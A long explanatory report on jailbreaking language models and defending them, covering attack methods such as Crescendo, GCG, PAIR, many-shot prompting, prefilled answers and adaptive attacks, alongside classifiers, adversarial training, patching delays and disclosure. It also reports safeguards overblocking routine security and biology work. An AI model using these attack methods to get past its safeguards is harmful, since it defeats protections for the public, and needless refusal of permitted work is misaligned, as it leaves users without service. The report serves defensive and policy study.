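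The time and money a jailbreak takes come closer to showing whether safeguards would discourage a particular attacker. A criminal with little time may give up after an afternoon, while a government can afford $14,000. However, FAR.AI's prices cover only the use of the model. They leave out the cost of obtaining software like FAR.AI's and the risk of a ban or an investigation.

An attacker can also choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 may send some attackers to other models. A universal jailbreak has to be found only once and remains useful until the developer patches it. If 1,000 people share one that cost $14,000 to find, the cost is $14 each.

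## Defences inside the model and around it

Developers can make jailbreaks harder to find by retraining the model or by surrounding it with systems that block what the model lets through. The best-protected products do both, but they rely heavily on the surrounding systems because retraining has often failed against attackers who adapt to it.

### Retraining the model

The most direct approach is to filter dangerous knowledge out of the model's training data. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a survey of practice at the large AI companies that belong to the Forum, explains why filtering has limits. The biology that helps someone modify a pathogen also helps someone design a vaccine, and a model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless material. A user can also paste the missing knowledge into the prompt.

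Adversarial training leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to refuse disguised requests as well as plain ones. Developers collect jailbreaks that work, pair each one with a refusal, train the model on the pairs and then look for new jailbreaks. In symbols, they want the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of E[ max over T in A of L(θ; T(H), refusal) ].

H is a harmful request, T is a disguise from the set A of attacks used in training, and L is large when the model is unlikely to refuse. E is the average over many requests. The goal is good behaviour under the worst attack in A, which doesn't guarantee good behaviour under attacks outside A. In HarmBench (2024), Mazeika, Phan and colleagues trained a small model against a constantly updated pool of GCG suffixes. GCG then rarely worked on the model, but PAIR and TAP, which write natural-sounding prompts, still often did.

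The Frontier Model Forum calls adversarial training a baseline defence that can turn into a "cat-and-mouse dynamic". It also warns that repeatedly patching a model this way can make it refuse legitimate requests, such as medical questions.

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to avoid chasing individual attacks. Whatever the disguise, they reasoned, the model has to pass through some internal state associated with harmful content in order to write it. Their training uses one collection of harmful text and another of ordinary conversation, and minimises

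c₁ × max(0, cos(h_old, h_new)) on harmful text + c₂ × ‖h_old − h_new‖ on ordinary text.

Here h_old and h_new are the model's activations before and after training, and c₁ and c₂ are weights. The cosine is 1 when two sets of activations point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. Training therefore pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction, which tends to make the model produce nonsense, and keeps the others unchanged. Across a range of attacks, this training cut compliance with harmful requests by about 87% in a Mistral model and 90% in a Llama model, with little loss of general ability.

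But more than half of the automated Crescendo attempts described earlier still succeeded against a model with circuit breakers. In that test, the model's activations came to look more like those for harmless text as a conversation escalated, so a defence that acts on harmful-looking activations had little to act on.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024, has the model reason about the safety policy before it answers. Ordinary safety training leaves a model to infer the rules from examples of good and bad answers. Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), in *Deliberative Alignment*, describe how OpenAI taught its o-series reasoning models the rules themselves:

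1. A reasoning model receives a request along with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
2. A judge model that also has the policy discards the weak examples.
3. The developer deletes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that the judge model finds consistent with the policy.

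OpenAI's o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, which is unusual because training against jailbreaks tends to make a model more cautious overall. But in later tests by Xu and colleagues, presenting a harmful request as a routine task worked about two-thirds of the time on o1-mini, another o-series model. A model that has learned the safety rules can still fail to identify a request they cover, and some reasoning models identify it correctly but then reason their way to complying.

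### Twelve defences re-tested

The inventors of a defence usually test it against existing attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. The defences included protective prompts, retrained models, input filters and methods that rely on a secret the attacker doesn't have. The researchers adapted general search methods, such as gradient-guided search and reinforcement learning, to each defence, and ran a contest with more than 500 human participants.

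Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the papers that introduced those defences had mostly reported success rates close to zero. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against circuit breakers and 71% of the time against a filter named PIGuard, the most resistant of the 12.

Most of these defences were designed to stop prompt injection, not jailbreaks. The researchers also had plenty of computing power and no accounts that could be banned, so their results don't show how much effort it would take to break a commercial product. They do undermine the low attack success rates reported in papers that tested a defence only against older attacks. The same caution applies to some of the evidence for Claude Fable 5. At the model's launch, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on single harmful cybersecurity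 requests and that none had worked, but developers can train a classifier on public techniques.

### Classifiers that learn from written rules

A developer can quickly build a classifier by instructing an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, but running a large model on every message is slow and expensive. A smaller model trained for the job takes longer to develop but costs less per message, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A linear probe is cheaper still. It is a simple formula that checks for a pattern in the activations the main model has already computed. Developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model.

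The best-documented trained system is Anthropic's, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In Anthropic's example, a recipe for mustard is allowed but a recipe for mustard gas is not. A language model uses the rules to write many permitted and forbidden requests and answers, then translates them and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic uses these examples to train one classifier for inputs and another for outputs. The output classifier estimates whether the answer is harmful after every token, so it can stop an answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer edits the rules and generates new examples.

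Anthropic recruited 183 people to test an early version of its classifiers. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, and nobody found one technique that worked on all ten. But this version blocked too many harmless requests to be practical, so the company built a more lenient one. Of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against the model without classifiers, compared with 4.4% with the new ones.

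The 3,000 hours of failed attempts tested a system that was too strict for commercial use. Anthropic then invited the public to attack a demonstration system in February 2025. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed the design in two main ways. The new output check reads the answer together with the conversation, because some answers look harmless without the question. A first stage, which uses a probe on the main model's activations and needs little compute, screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage that needs more.

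| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| What the output check reads | The answer alone | The answer and the conversation |
| Extra refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05 percentage points |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Human red-teaming | 3,000 hours on the early version, then the public challenge | 1,700 hours |
| Universal jailbreaks found | None in the early version, one in the public challenge | None |

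The fall in cost also matters for safety. A company has a strong reason to limit its classifiers to a few subjects if they add a quarter to the cost of running each request, but it can easily accept an extra 1% across a whole product.

### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that 100 of a million requests are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones would flag 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones.

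| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |
| All requests | About 5,100 | About 994,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of about 5,100 flagged requests are harmful, or 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of requests that are harmful, t the share of those that the classifier catches and f the false-positive rate, then

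share of flags that are harmful = pt ÷ (pt + (1 − p)f).

Catching more attacks barely helps here, because raising the detection rate t from 99% to 100% adds only one correct flag. Cutting the false-positive rate f to 0.05% removes about 4,500 false alarms and raises the share of flags that are correct to about 17%. For half of the flags to be correct, f would have to be about one in 10,000.

A second check can reduce the false alarms. If it also catches 99% of harmful requests and clears 95% of the harmless ones that the first check flagged, about 250 false alarms remain alongside 98 real attacks. OpenAI's two-stage monitoring and Anthropic's 2026 classifiers both use this approach. The benefit will be smaller if both stages wrongly flag the same harmless requests.

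In the example, the classifier flags about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one, so a company that banned every flagged account would mostly be banning people for harmless requests. Sending flagged requests to a weaker model does much less damage when the classifier is wrong.

False alarms also add up over a long session. At a false-positive rate of 0.5% per request, a user who sends 20 harmless requests has nearly a 10% chance of being blocked at least once, assuming errors are independent. In practice errors cluster, so a virologist may be blocked often while most people never are.

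A company can tolerate more errors when it monitors conversations after the model has answered, because a wrong flag takes up a reviewer's time but doesn't interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which Claude briefly assesses the safety of each conversation after responding. On Fable 5, this flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. In a million conversations, that rate could mean about 10,000 false alarms, so human reviewers need the priority score that Claude attaches. The comparison also treats the stronger classifier's verdicts as correct, so the 78% doesn't account for misuse that both systems miss.

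### How Anthropic protects Claude Fable 5

The cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 sort requests into four categories. Anthropic published the list in mid-2026, with examples of each.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, moving stolen data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better control who has access |
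| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, log analysis, incident response, studying existing malware | Allow |

The high-risk category is the hardest to police with a classifier. A penetration tester, whom a company pays to break into its systems, does much the same work as a criminal hacker. The difference is that the company has authorised the tester, which the text of a request can't prove.

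Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A wide margin catches more harmful requests. It can also limit the harm from narrow jailbreaks, because a trick that moves the boundary of what is blocked only a little may unlock only low-risk work that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway.

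The margin originally covered almost all of biology. Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It dropped that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with risky research that looks ordinary, and because its models had become better at real laboratory problems. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Such predictions are useful in gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic's strongest models outperformed specialised protein models on this test without being trained for the task.

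At launch, requests that the classifier blocked always went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, which, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. By November, biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5. The classifier achieves little if the substitute can do the harmful task, so Anthropic has to check whether it can each time it upgrades the substitute.

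Anthropic's rule of keeping traffic for 30 days affected only business customers who had previously arranged for it to keep none, since Anthropic already retained consumers' conversations. The company wants to catch attacks spread over many requests and thieves who use a customer's stolen credentials. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour.

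Many customers in regulated industries found the rule hard to accept, since the law may restrict who can see legal files or drug-safety reports. Anthropic responded with a system that lets customers store the data in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys. Automated monitoring still analyses the traffic, but the alerts can go to the customer's staff without Anthropic employees reviewing them. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that the system entered public beta on 24 November 2026. The system should work well against stolen credentials or a rogue employee, but it offers less protection if the people who receive the alerts are misusing the model.

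Trusted access addresses whether a user is authorised, which a classifier can't determine. Vetted security teams and life scientists can apply for Mythos, the version with fewer restrictions in their own field. Other safeguards stay on, so a biologist with access doesn't automatically get help with hacking. Another route restricts the task instead of checking the person. Business customers outside the programme can use Mythos 5.2 through a product that scans code for flaws and tracks repairs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

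A vetted user may lose control of their account, which is why the Frontier Model Forum suggests requiring stronger security from users with extra access. Vetting also excludes honest people who can't get through the process. In September, Anthropic limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the government, according to the company's *Made with Fable 5.1*.

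### OpenAI's and Google's arrangements

OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra have much the same components as Anthropic's but differ mainly in how they respond to a flag. Anthropic's Fable 5 passes the request to another model. OpenAI blocks the answer and may treat the account more strictly afterwards, so two people can get different answers to the same question.

Using an account's history should reduce false positives for established customers, because the same request is less alarming from someone with years of ordinary use. New customers may face more false positives, and a stolen account with a good record becomes more valuable. Errors do less harm with Fable 5's fallback, but it depends on having a weaker model that is both useful and safe. OpenAI has also moved toward letting customers hold their monitoring data. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a policy similar to Anthropic's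 a month earlier.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes the steps the company takes when a model becomes capable enough that it could enable severe harm. Before general release, the company chooses safeguards, tests them and prepares a case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards can include safety training, monitoring, account moderation, jailbreak detection, user verification and bug bounties. Google applies them "as appropriate", so the framework doesn't commit it to any particular set for Gemini 4.

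Google released ShieldGemma, a family of safety classifiers with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters that anyone can download. Meta offers a similar model, Llama Guard. These classifiers help businesses that build their own products on open-weight models.

The three companies' documents describe intentions and internal tests. Defences described in similar terms can differ greatly in strength. In July, for example, FAR.AI measured a large gap between Google's model and the other two.

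### What layers add

Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tested 15 defences that act on the input or the output against five strong attacks chosen from an initial 19. No defence was best in every case, but well-chosen combinations gave substantial protection with little loss in the quality of ordinary answers. However, they selected the attacks for their success on unprotected models and used only single prompts. An attacker who targets the combination would probably do better.

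Combining filters can also block more harmless requests. If any one of three filters can block a request, and each wrongly blocks a different 0.5% of harmless requests, together they wrongly block about 1.5%. Before measuring protection, Luo and Han therefore discarded combinations that lowered answer quality too much.

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found in *STACK* that layered safeguards can fail together. Layers still help because an attacker has to spend time finding an attack that gets through them all, and failed attempts may attract attention. Suppose each failed attempt has a 1% chance of getting the account banned. An attacker who needs 100 attempts has a 37% chance of avoiding a ban, but one who needs 1,000 has a chance of about 0.004%. Attackers could improve those odds by opening new accounts, so identity checks are also part of the defence.

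Layered defences also protect against the developer's own mistakes. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. Any protection in those exchanges had to come from the other layers.

Evidence from actual misuse is thin. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents cases the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Strong safeguards may be part of the reason, but Fable 5 had been available for only part of the summer, and the report covers only some of the misuse that Anthropic noticed.

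### Complaints about overblocking

Fable 5's wide margin affected security professionals almost immediately. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told CSO that the system rerouted routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics. Anthropic later listed similar tasks as benign. Fortune (2026) reported that Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, also called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

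Safeguards also intervene in ordinary office tasks. In Anthropic's own comparison of models on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on any task where a safeguard intervened. Someone who pays for the strongest model and is switched to a weaker one halfway through a project gets less than they paid for, even if the system never formally refuses.

Anthropic accepted that the blocks would frustrate people. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) argues that perfecting the classifiers first would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months for everyone. It also explains why harmless and dangerous biology are hard to separate. Making a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from a component of snake venom. An attacker can use this overlap to make a dangerous project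 look like medicine.

The reply is reasonable for a temporary measure, and Anthropic has since loosened the safeguards. To fix the biology classifier, it rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts to comment, generated new training data and retrained. In August it reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Cybersecurity took longer, partly because a classifier Anthropic added in June had increased false positives in routine coding. Fable 5.1 reduced cybersecurity interventions per session by about 60% in September, and Pogorelec reports a further 60% drop with Fable 5.2 in November. If both figures applied to the same mix of users, about 16% of the original interventions would remain.

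A classifier can block less often without becoming more accurate. Part of September's reduction came from a policy change, when Anthropic decided to let Fable 5.1 look for software flaws but not write exploits. The company says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as before. Franco's tests offer limited support for the September version, since neither of his two attacks got Fable 5.1 to develop a software exploit.

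Professional biologists have gained the least, because Fable 5.1 still sends their research questions to a weaker model. The August update did not lift this restriction for virology, toxicology or molecular design. Anthropic offers these users vetted access, so how much overblocking hinders their work will depend on how quickly the company approves applications and whom it accepts.

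## How jailbreaks are patched and how long it takes

A patch stops a known jailbreak by changing the model, a classifier or the surrounding system. Developers can often block the exact prompt that someone reports, but blocking the many other prompts that work for the same reason is much harder. Companies publish little about how long either takes.

### From a report to a release

The developer first has to learn that the jailbreak exists. Users and outside testers report some, and others turn up on public forums. Finding a successful jailbreak in the logs takes a slower check afterward, because the live classifiers missed it. Companies also search for jailbreaks themselves. OpenAI's automated search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The company continued testing after release.

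Engineers then try to reproduce the result. Models answer partly at random, so a working jailbreak can fail when it is tried again. In the Best-of-N tests, successful prompts worked again only about 20% of the time. At that rate, someone who sent a reported prompt five more times would get only refusals about a third of the time and might wrongly dismiss the report. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a US government process that would also reproduce variants of each reported attack and try them on other companies' models.

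Reproducing the attack also helps engineers find which layer failed. If the model wrote a harmful answer and a classifier blocked it, the model needs work. If the system withheld harmful text but let an agent take a harmful action, the controls on the agent's tools need work. The security company Penligent notes that calling every such result a successful jailbreak hides how different the repairs are.

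Developers can rewrite a system prompt or ban an account without training a model. Rewriting the system prompt changes only one product, and the model may still ignore the new instructions under attack. Banning an account stops one user, but the technique still works for everyone else who has it. Retraining a classifier can block the technique for all users without changing the main model. Retraining the main model can correct the behaviour itself, but it also changes parameters that the model uses for ordinary work.

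In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute spent months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and the flaws it found needed several kinds of fix. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more than a dozen detailed reports from the Institute. OpenAI responded to some by training its classifiers further and to others by correcting how it enforced its policies. A few of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful content enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. Engineers can repair these much like other software bugs.

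Before releasing a patch, the developer has to check whether it blocks harmless requests. A classifier typically gives each request a score and blocks those above a threshold, so lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests (false positives). To tell whether a new classifier is better or merely stricter, testers can compare how many attacks it and the old one catch at the same false-positive rate. When Anthropic instead loosened Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it checked that the new version still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research requests.

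Releasing the patch is easier than with most software, because a company that runs the model on its own servers can update it for everyone at once. But if business customers can still choose older versions, retraining the newest version doesn't patch the older ones.

Attackers can then start testing the patched system. In the 2025 exercise, the Institute attacked again after each round of fixes, and the two teams met about once a week. By the end, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI had turned off account bans for the Institute's testers, but expected that an ordinary attacker would eventually lose their account. A patch can therefore be useful even if it only makes attackers trigger more flags while developing the next jailbreak.

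### Why there is no faulty line to correct

Suppose a program lets an attacker take over a computer by entering a name longer than 100 characters. A programmer can find the line that copies the name and add a check on the name's length. That check stops every overlong name, including those nobody has tried.

Whether a language model refuses a request depends on calculations involving billions of parameters, and a classifier works in much the same way. Developers train both on examples, and from these the models learn an approximate boundary between what to allow and what to block. CNAS points out that better examples make the boundary more accurate, but no model generalises perfectly. Training on a reported jailbreak moves the boundary around that prompt, but a slightly different prompt may still get through.

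Nobody can list all the variants of a jailbreak. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible strings of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test, so developers have to test a sample and hope the patch also works on the rest.

Even a patch that covers most variants can fail against a persistent attacker. If it blocks a share c of all rewordings, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k rewordings gets through is

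1 − c^k.

If attempts were independent, a patch that blocks 94% of rewordings would let at least one of ten through 46% of the time, and at least one of 50 through 95% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent. Someone who keeps making similar changes may keep failing for the same reason, but an attacker can also learn from each failure. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the automated technique that the AI Security Institute announced in February 2026, needs only the system's responses to improve its attacks, so an attacker could run it again after each patch.

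GPT-5.6 seems to have followed this pattern. According to Penligent, the Institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing. OpenAI dealt with the specific jailbreaks it received, but the Institute expected people to find similar ones.

Software patches can also miss closely related flaws, so patching a model differs from patching software partly in degree. But a programmer who understands a bug can often rule out every bug of that kind, while a developer who patches a model usually has only test results to show whether the patch works.

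### How long public jailbreaks lasted

Some of the best data on how long jailbreaks survive comes from *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. Five of the prompts worked on more than 95% of forbidden questions with both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days.

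That figure measures how long the prompt circulated, not how long OpenAI took to fix a flaw after hearing about it, because a prompt can stay on a website long after it stops working. The researchers' tests on three versions of GPT-3.5 are more informative, and used 55 prompts from the 11 main jailbreak communities and 129 from smaller ones.

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | No jailbreak | Main communities, average | Main communities, best prompt | Smaller communities, average | Smaller communities, best prompt |
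|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

Little changed between March and June, so OpenAI must have made the main fix in the nearly five months between the June and November versions. It did not announce the fix. Shen and colleagues inferred a new safeguard partly because the November version refused even to add one and one when the question was accompanied by an old jailbreak prompt.

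In November, GPT-3.5 answered about 42% of the questions when they were asked plainly, but only 10% when a well-known jailbreak was added. The safeguard seems to have been triggered more by the jailbreak prompts than by the harm in the questions, as with Llama 3.1 in Chu and colleagues' tests.

This kind of fix is vulnerable to rewording. When the researchers altered 10% of the words in the most effective prompts, the highest success rate rose from 47.7% to 85.7%. They typically needed fewer than ten rewordings to improve on a prompt's earlier score. Three prompts from smaller communities still worked more than 80% of the time without changes, perhaps because OpenAI had concentrated on the popular ones.

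Shen and colleagues also found 28 accounts that had each kept refining jailbreaks for more than 100 days. However, their data predate the classifiers that leading developers now use to protect their strongest models, so the study is weak evidence of how long a jailbreak would last on Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

### Training a defence from one example

One way to deal with rewording is to produce the variants before the attackers do. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested whether a developer could block a whole type of attack after seeing only one example. Their most successful method had four steps:

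1. The developer observes one successful jailbreak of a given type.
2. A language model summarises how it works and writes imitations aimed at other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each type of attack.
3. The developer trains an input classifier on the imitations, along with ordinary harmless conversations.
4. The developer sets the blocking threshold to keep the refusal rate about where it was before.

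The researchers tested the classifier against six known attacks, including Crescendo, many-shot prompting and ciphers, on GPT-4o and two small open-weight models. After the classifier had learned from one example of each, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by a factor of more than 240. For variants it had not seen, such as a different cipher, the success rate fell by a factor of more than 15. Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly.

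The imitations accounted for much of the improvement. When the researchers trained the classifier on the observed examples alone, attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with about 1.3% with the full set. They also had a language model write filters that searched for specific text patterns. These worked well on the original attacks but much less well on the variants, the same weakness that rewording exposed in GPT-3.5.

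A fifteenfold reduction is substantial, but the researchers chose the variants in advance, whereas real attackers could study the patched system and look for attacks it still misses. When Nasr, Carlini and colleagues let attackers adapt to 12 published defences, most of the defences failed. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how their method works might design attacks around it. They also suspect that the false positive rate was low partly because they trained the classifier on the same collection of conversations they used to measure that rate.

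The experiment counted examples rather than days, so it left out the time a company needs to notice the attack, test the patch and approve it. It also assumed that the developer could recognise a jailbroken answer after the fact.

How much that time matters depends on the harm. Someone who needs a month of tailored help with a weapon may fail if the developer patches the jailbreak within a week. If one answer is enough to cause serious harm, even a same-day patch comes too late. Peng and colleagues therefore warn against relying on rapid response alone in such cases.

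### Days from report to fix

Outsiders mostly can't tell how long developers take to fix a jailbreak after someone reports it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call the speed of companies' responses "opaque" and propose an independent body that would publish the time to fix for each model. Without such figures, nobody can rank developers on this, and the only evidence comes from a few scattered cases.

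| Developer | What it had to fix | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | One business day | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Security flaw in an agent product, June 2026 | Four days | SecurityWeek |
| OpenAI | More than a dozen reports on biology safeguards, May to August 2025 | No time given for each report | OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Reported bypass of Fable 5, June 2026 | 18 days from the US government's order to the new classifier's announcement | Anthropic |
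| Anthropic | False positives in Fable 5's biology classifier, 2026 | "Several weeks" | Anthropic |
| xAI | Universal jailbreak reported in October 2025 | Only an automated reply; no fix confirmed | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |

The two quickest fixes were for security flaws in products, not for jailbreaks. In the ChatGPT Agent case, a US government team could take control of a user's session about half the time by combining ordinary software vulnerabilities with hostile instructions to the agent. Engineers can often fix such vulnerabilities directly, so OpenAI's one-business-day fix is not a good guide to how quickly it usually patches jailbreaks.

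The two Anthropic cases suggest that retraining a classifier takes weeks, but they are a poor basis for a general estimate because one involved unusual government pressure and the other aimed to reduce false positives. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock.

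Finding a new jailbreak can be much faster than fixing an old one. CNAS notes that in April 2026 the AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. Few attackers have the Institute's skill, but a team that works this quickly could easily outpace a developer that needs weeks for each fix.

Companies and researchers disagree about whether fixes have to be slow. Google has said that solving such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, as Peng and colleagues' classifier did in tests. Both sides have a point, because blocking a recognisable technique with a classifier is easier than changing the behaviour that the technique exploits. Many-shot prompting, for instance, exploits a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt,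 which a developer can't simply remove. Under its draft system for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic may raise the severity of one that exploits a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch.

### A public jailbreak that outlived an upgrade

Some developers leave known jailbreaks unfixed even when they release a new model. In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, on requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every request when the researchers asked directly, but when they used any of three jailbreaks, it complied with 98% to 100% of the requests in each subject.

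The simplest of the three attacks had been posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request to V4-Pro, and FAR.AI estimated that using it took about 15 minutes. The other two attacks succeeded 99.6% of the time. One, which claimed special authority for the user, took about 45 minutes to develop. The other, which supplied the opening of the model's answer, took about two and a half hours. All three left the model's abilities in biology, chemistry and coding almost intact.

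FAR.AI ran all the attacks in *Security Stress Test* through DeepSeek's own API, although the paper presents the result as a warning about open-weight releases. DeepSeek could have placed a classifier in front of the model on its own servers at any time, and could have trained V4-Pro against the public jailbreak before releasing it. The test is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek had not fixed a known problem that it could have fixed. It did not test the separate problem that DeepSeek cannot fix copies on other people's computers.

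In July, FAR.AI found a milder version of the same neglect in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI exploited in the two models belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers were already using defences against each one. Copying those defences doesn't require new research, but it takes more work than an ordinary patch, since the strongest safeguards in the test had taken more than a year of steady investment.

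### Why open-weight models can't be patched

Once people have downloaded a model's parameters, the developer can't change their copies. It can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one and pass it on. A company that hosts the model for customers can add its own classifiers, but these protect only the people who use its service.

A jailbreak that works on a released open-weight model will keep working on that version indefinitely. Old software has a similar problem, since many people never install updates, but most owners of a vulnerable computer want the patch because the flaw puts them at risk. The person running an open-weight model may be the attacker, who benefits from the flaw and has no reason to install an update.

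Davies reported in December 2025 that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Part of this gap probably exists because open-weight models lack classifiers and account bans. Slow patching would widen the gap over time, as more jailbreaks for each released version become public.

Developers who want to release a model's parameters have to build in protection beforehand. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. An attacker would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which takes more expertise than reusing a prompt from social media.

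Besides the drawbacks the Frontier Model Forum described, filtering training data is hard to correct. If the filter misses important documents, the developer may have to repeat much of the training to remove what the model learned from them, and retraining won't change copies already in circulation. Whatever filtering DeepSeek did, V4-Pro could still give detailed answers about severe threat scenarios.

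Another approach is tamper-resistant training, which aims to make a model's safeguards survive further training by someone else. While training the model, the developer simulates attempts to retrain it and adjusts its parameters so that those attempts fail. This is adversarial training against retraining methods instead of prompts, and it is likewise weak against attacks left out of the training. An attacker with a copy of the model can also try as many methods as their resources allow.

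Ordinary safety training offers little protection against retraining. Qi and colleagues found this even with their more deeply aligned version of Llama 2. They had not designed that model to resist tampering, so the result doesn't show that tamper-resistant methods fail.

Whether a flaw can be patched also affects whom researchers tell about it. FAR.AI reports flaws to the developer when the developer can fix them. When a flaw is unpatched or can't be patched, FAR.AI also tells policymakers, businesses and other researchers so that they can take the risk into account.

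## Reporting a jailbreak and rating its severity

Developers rely partly on outsiders to find the jailbreaks they miss. Someone who finds one can report it privately, publish it or keep quiet, and the best choice depends largely on whose model it is. A developer that learns of a jailbreak has to judge how serious it is, but no agreed severity scale exists yet.

### Where a finder can report

People sometimes find a jailbreak while working on something else. *From safety research prompt to cross model universal* describes a researcher who had built a safety research tool that wrote realistic transcripts of AI systems misbehaving. In September 2025, the researcher wondered whether a malicious person could repurpose the tool's prompt. After minor changes, the prompt drew detailed harmful answers to whatever question the researcher inserted.

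In software security, someone who finds a flaw usually follows coordinated disclosure. They tell the maker privately, wait for a fix or an agreed deadline, and then publish. The main bounty programmes for jailbreaks leave out publication.

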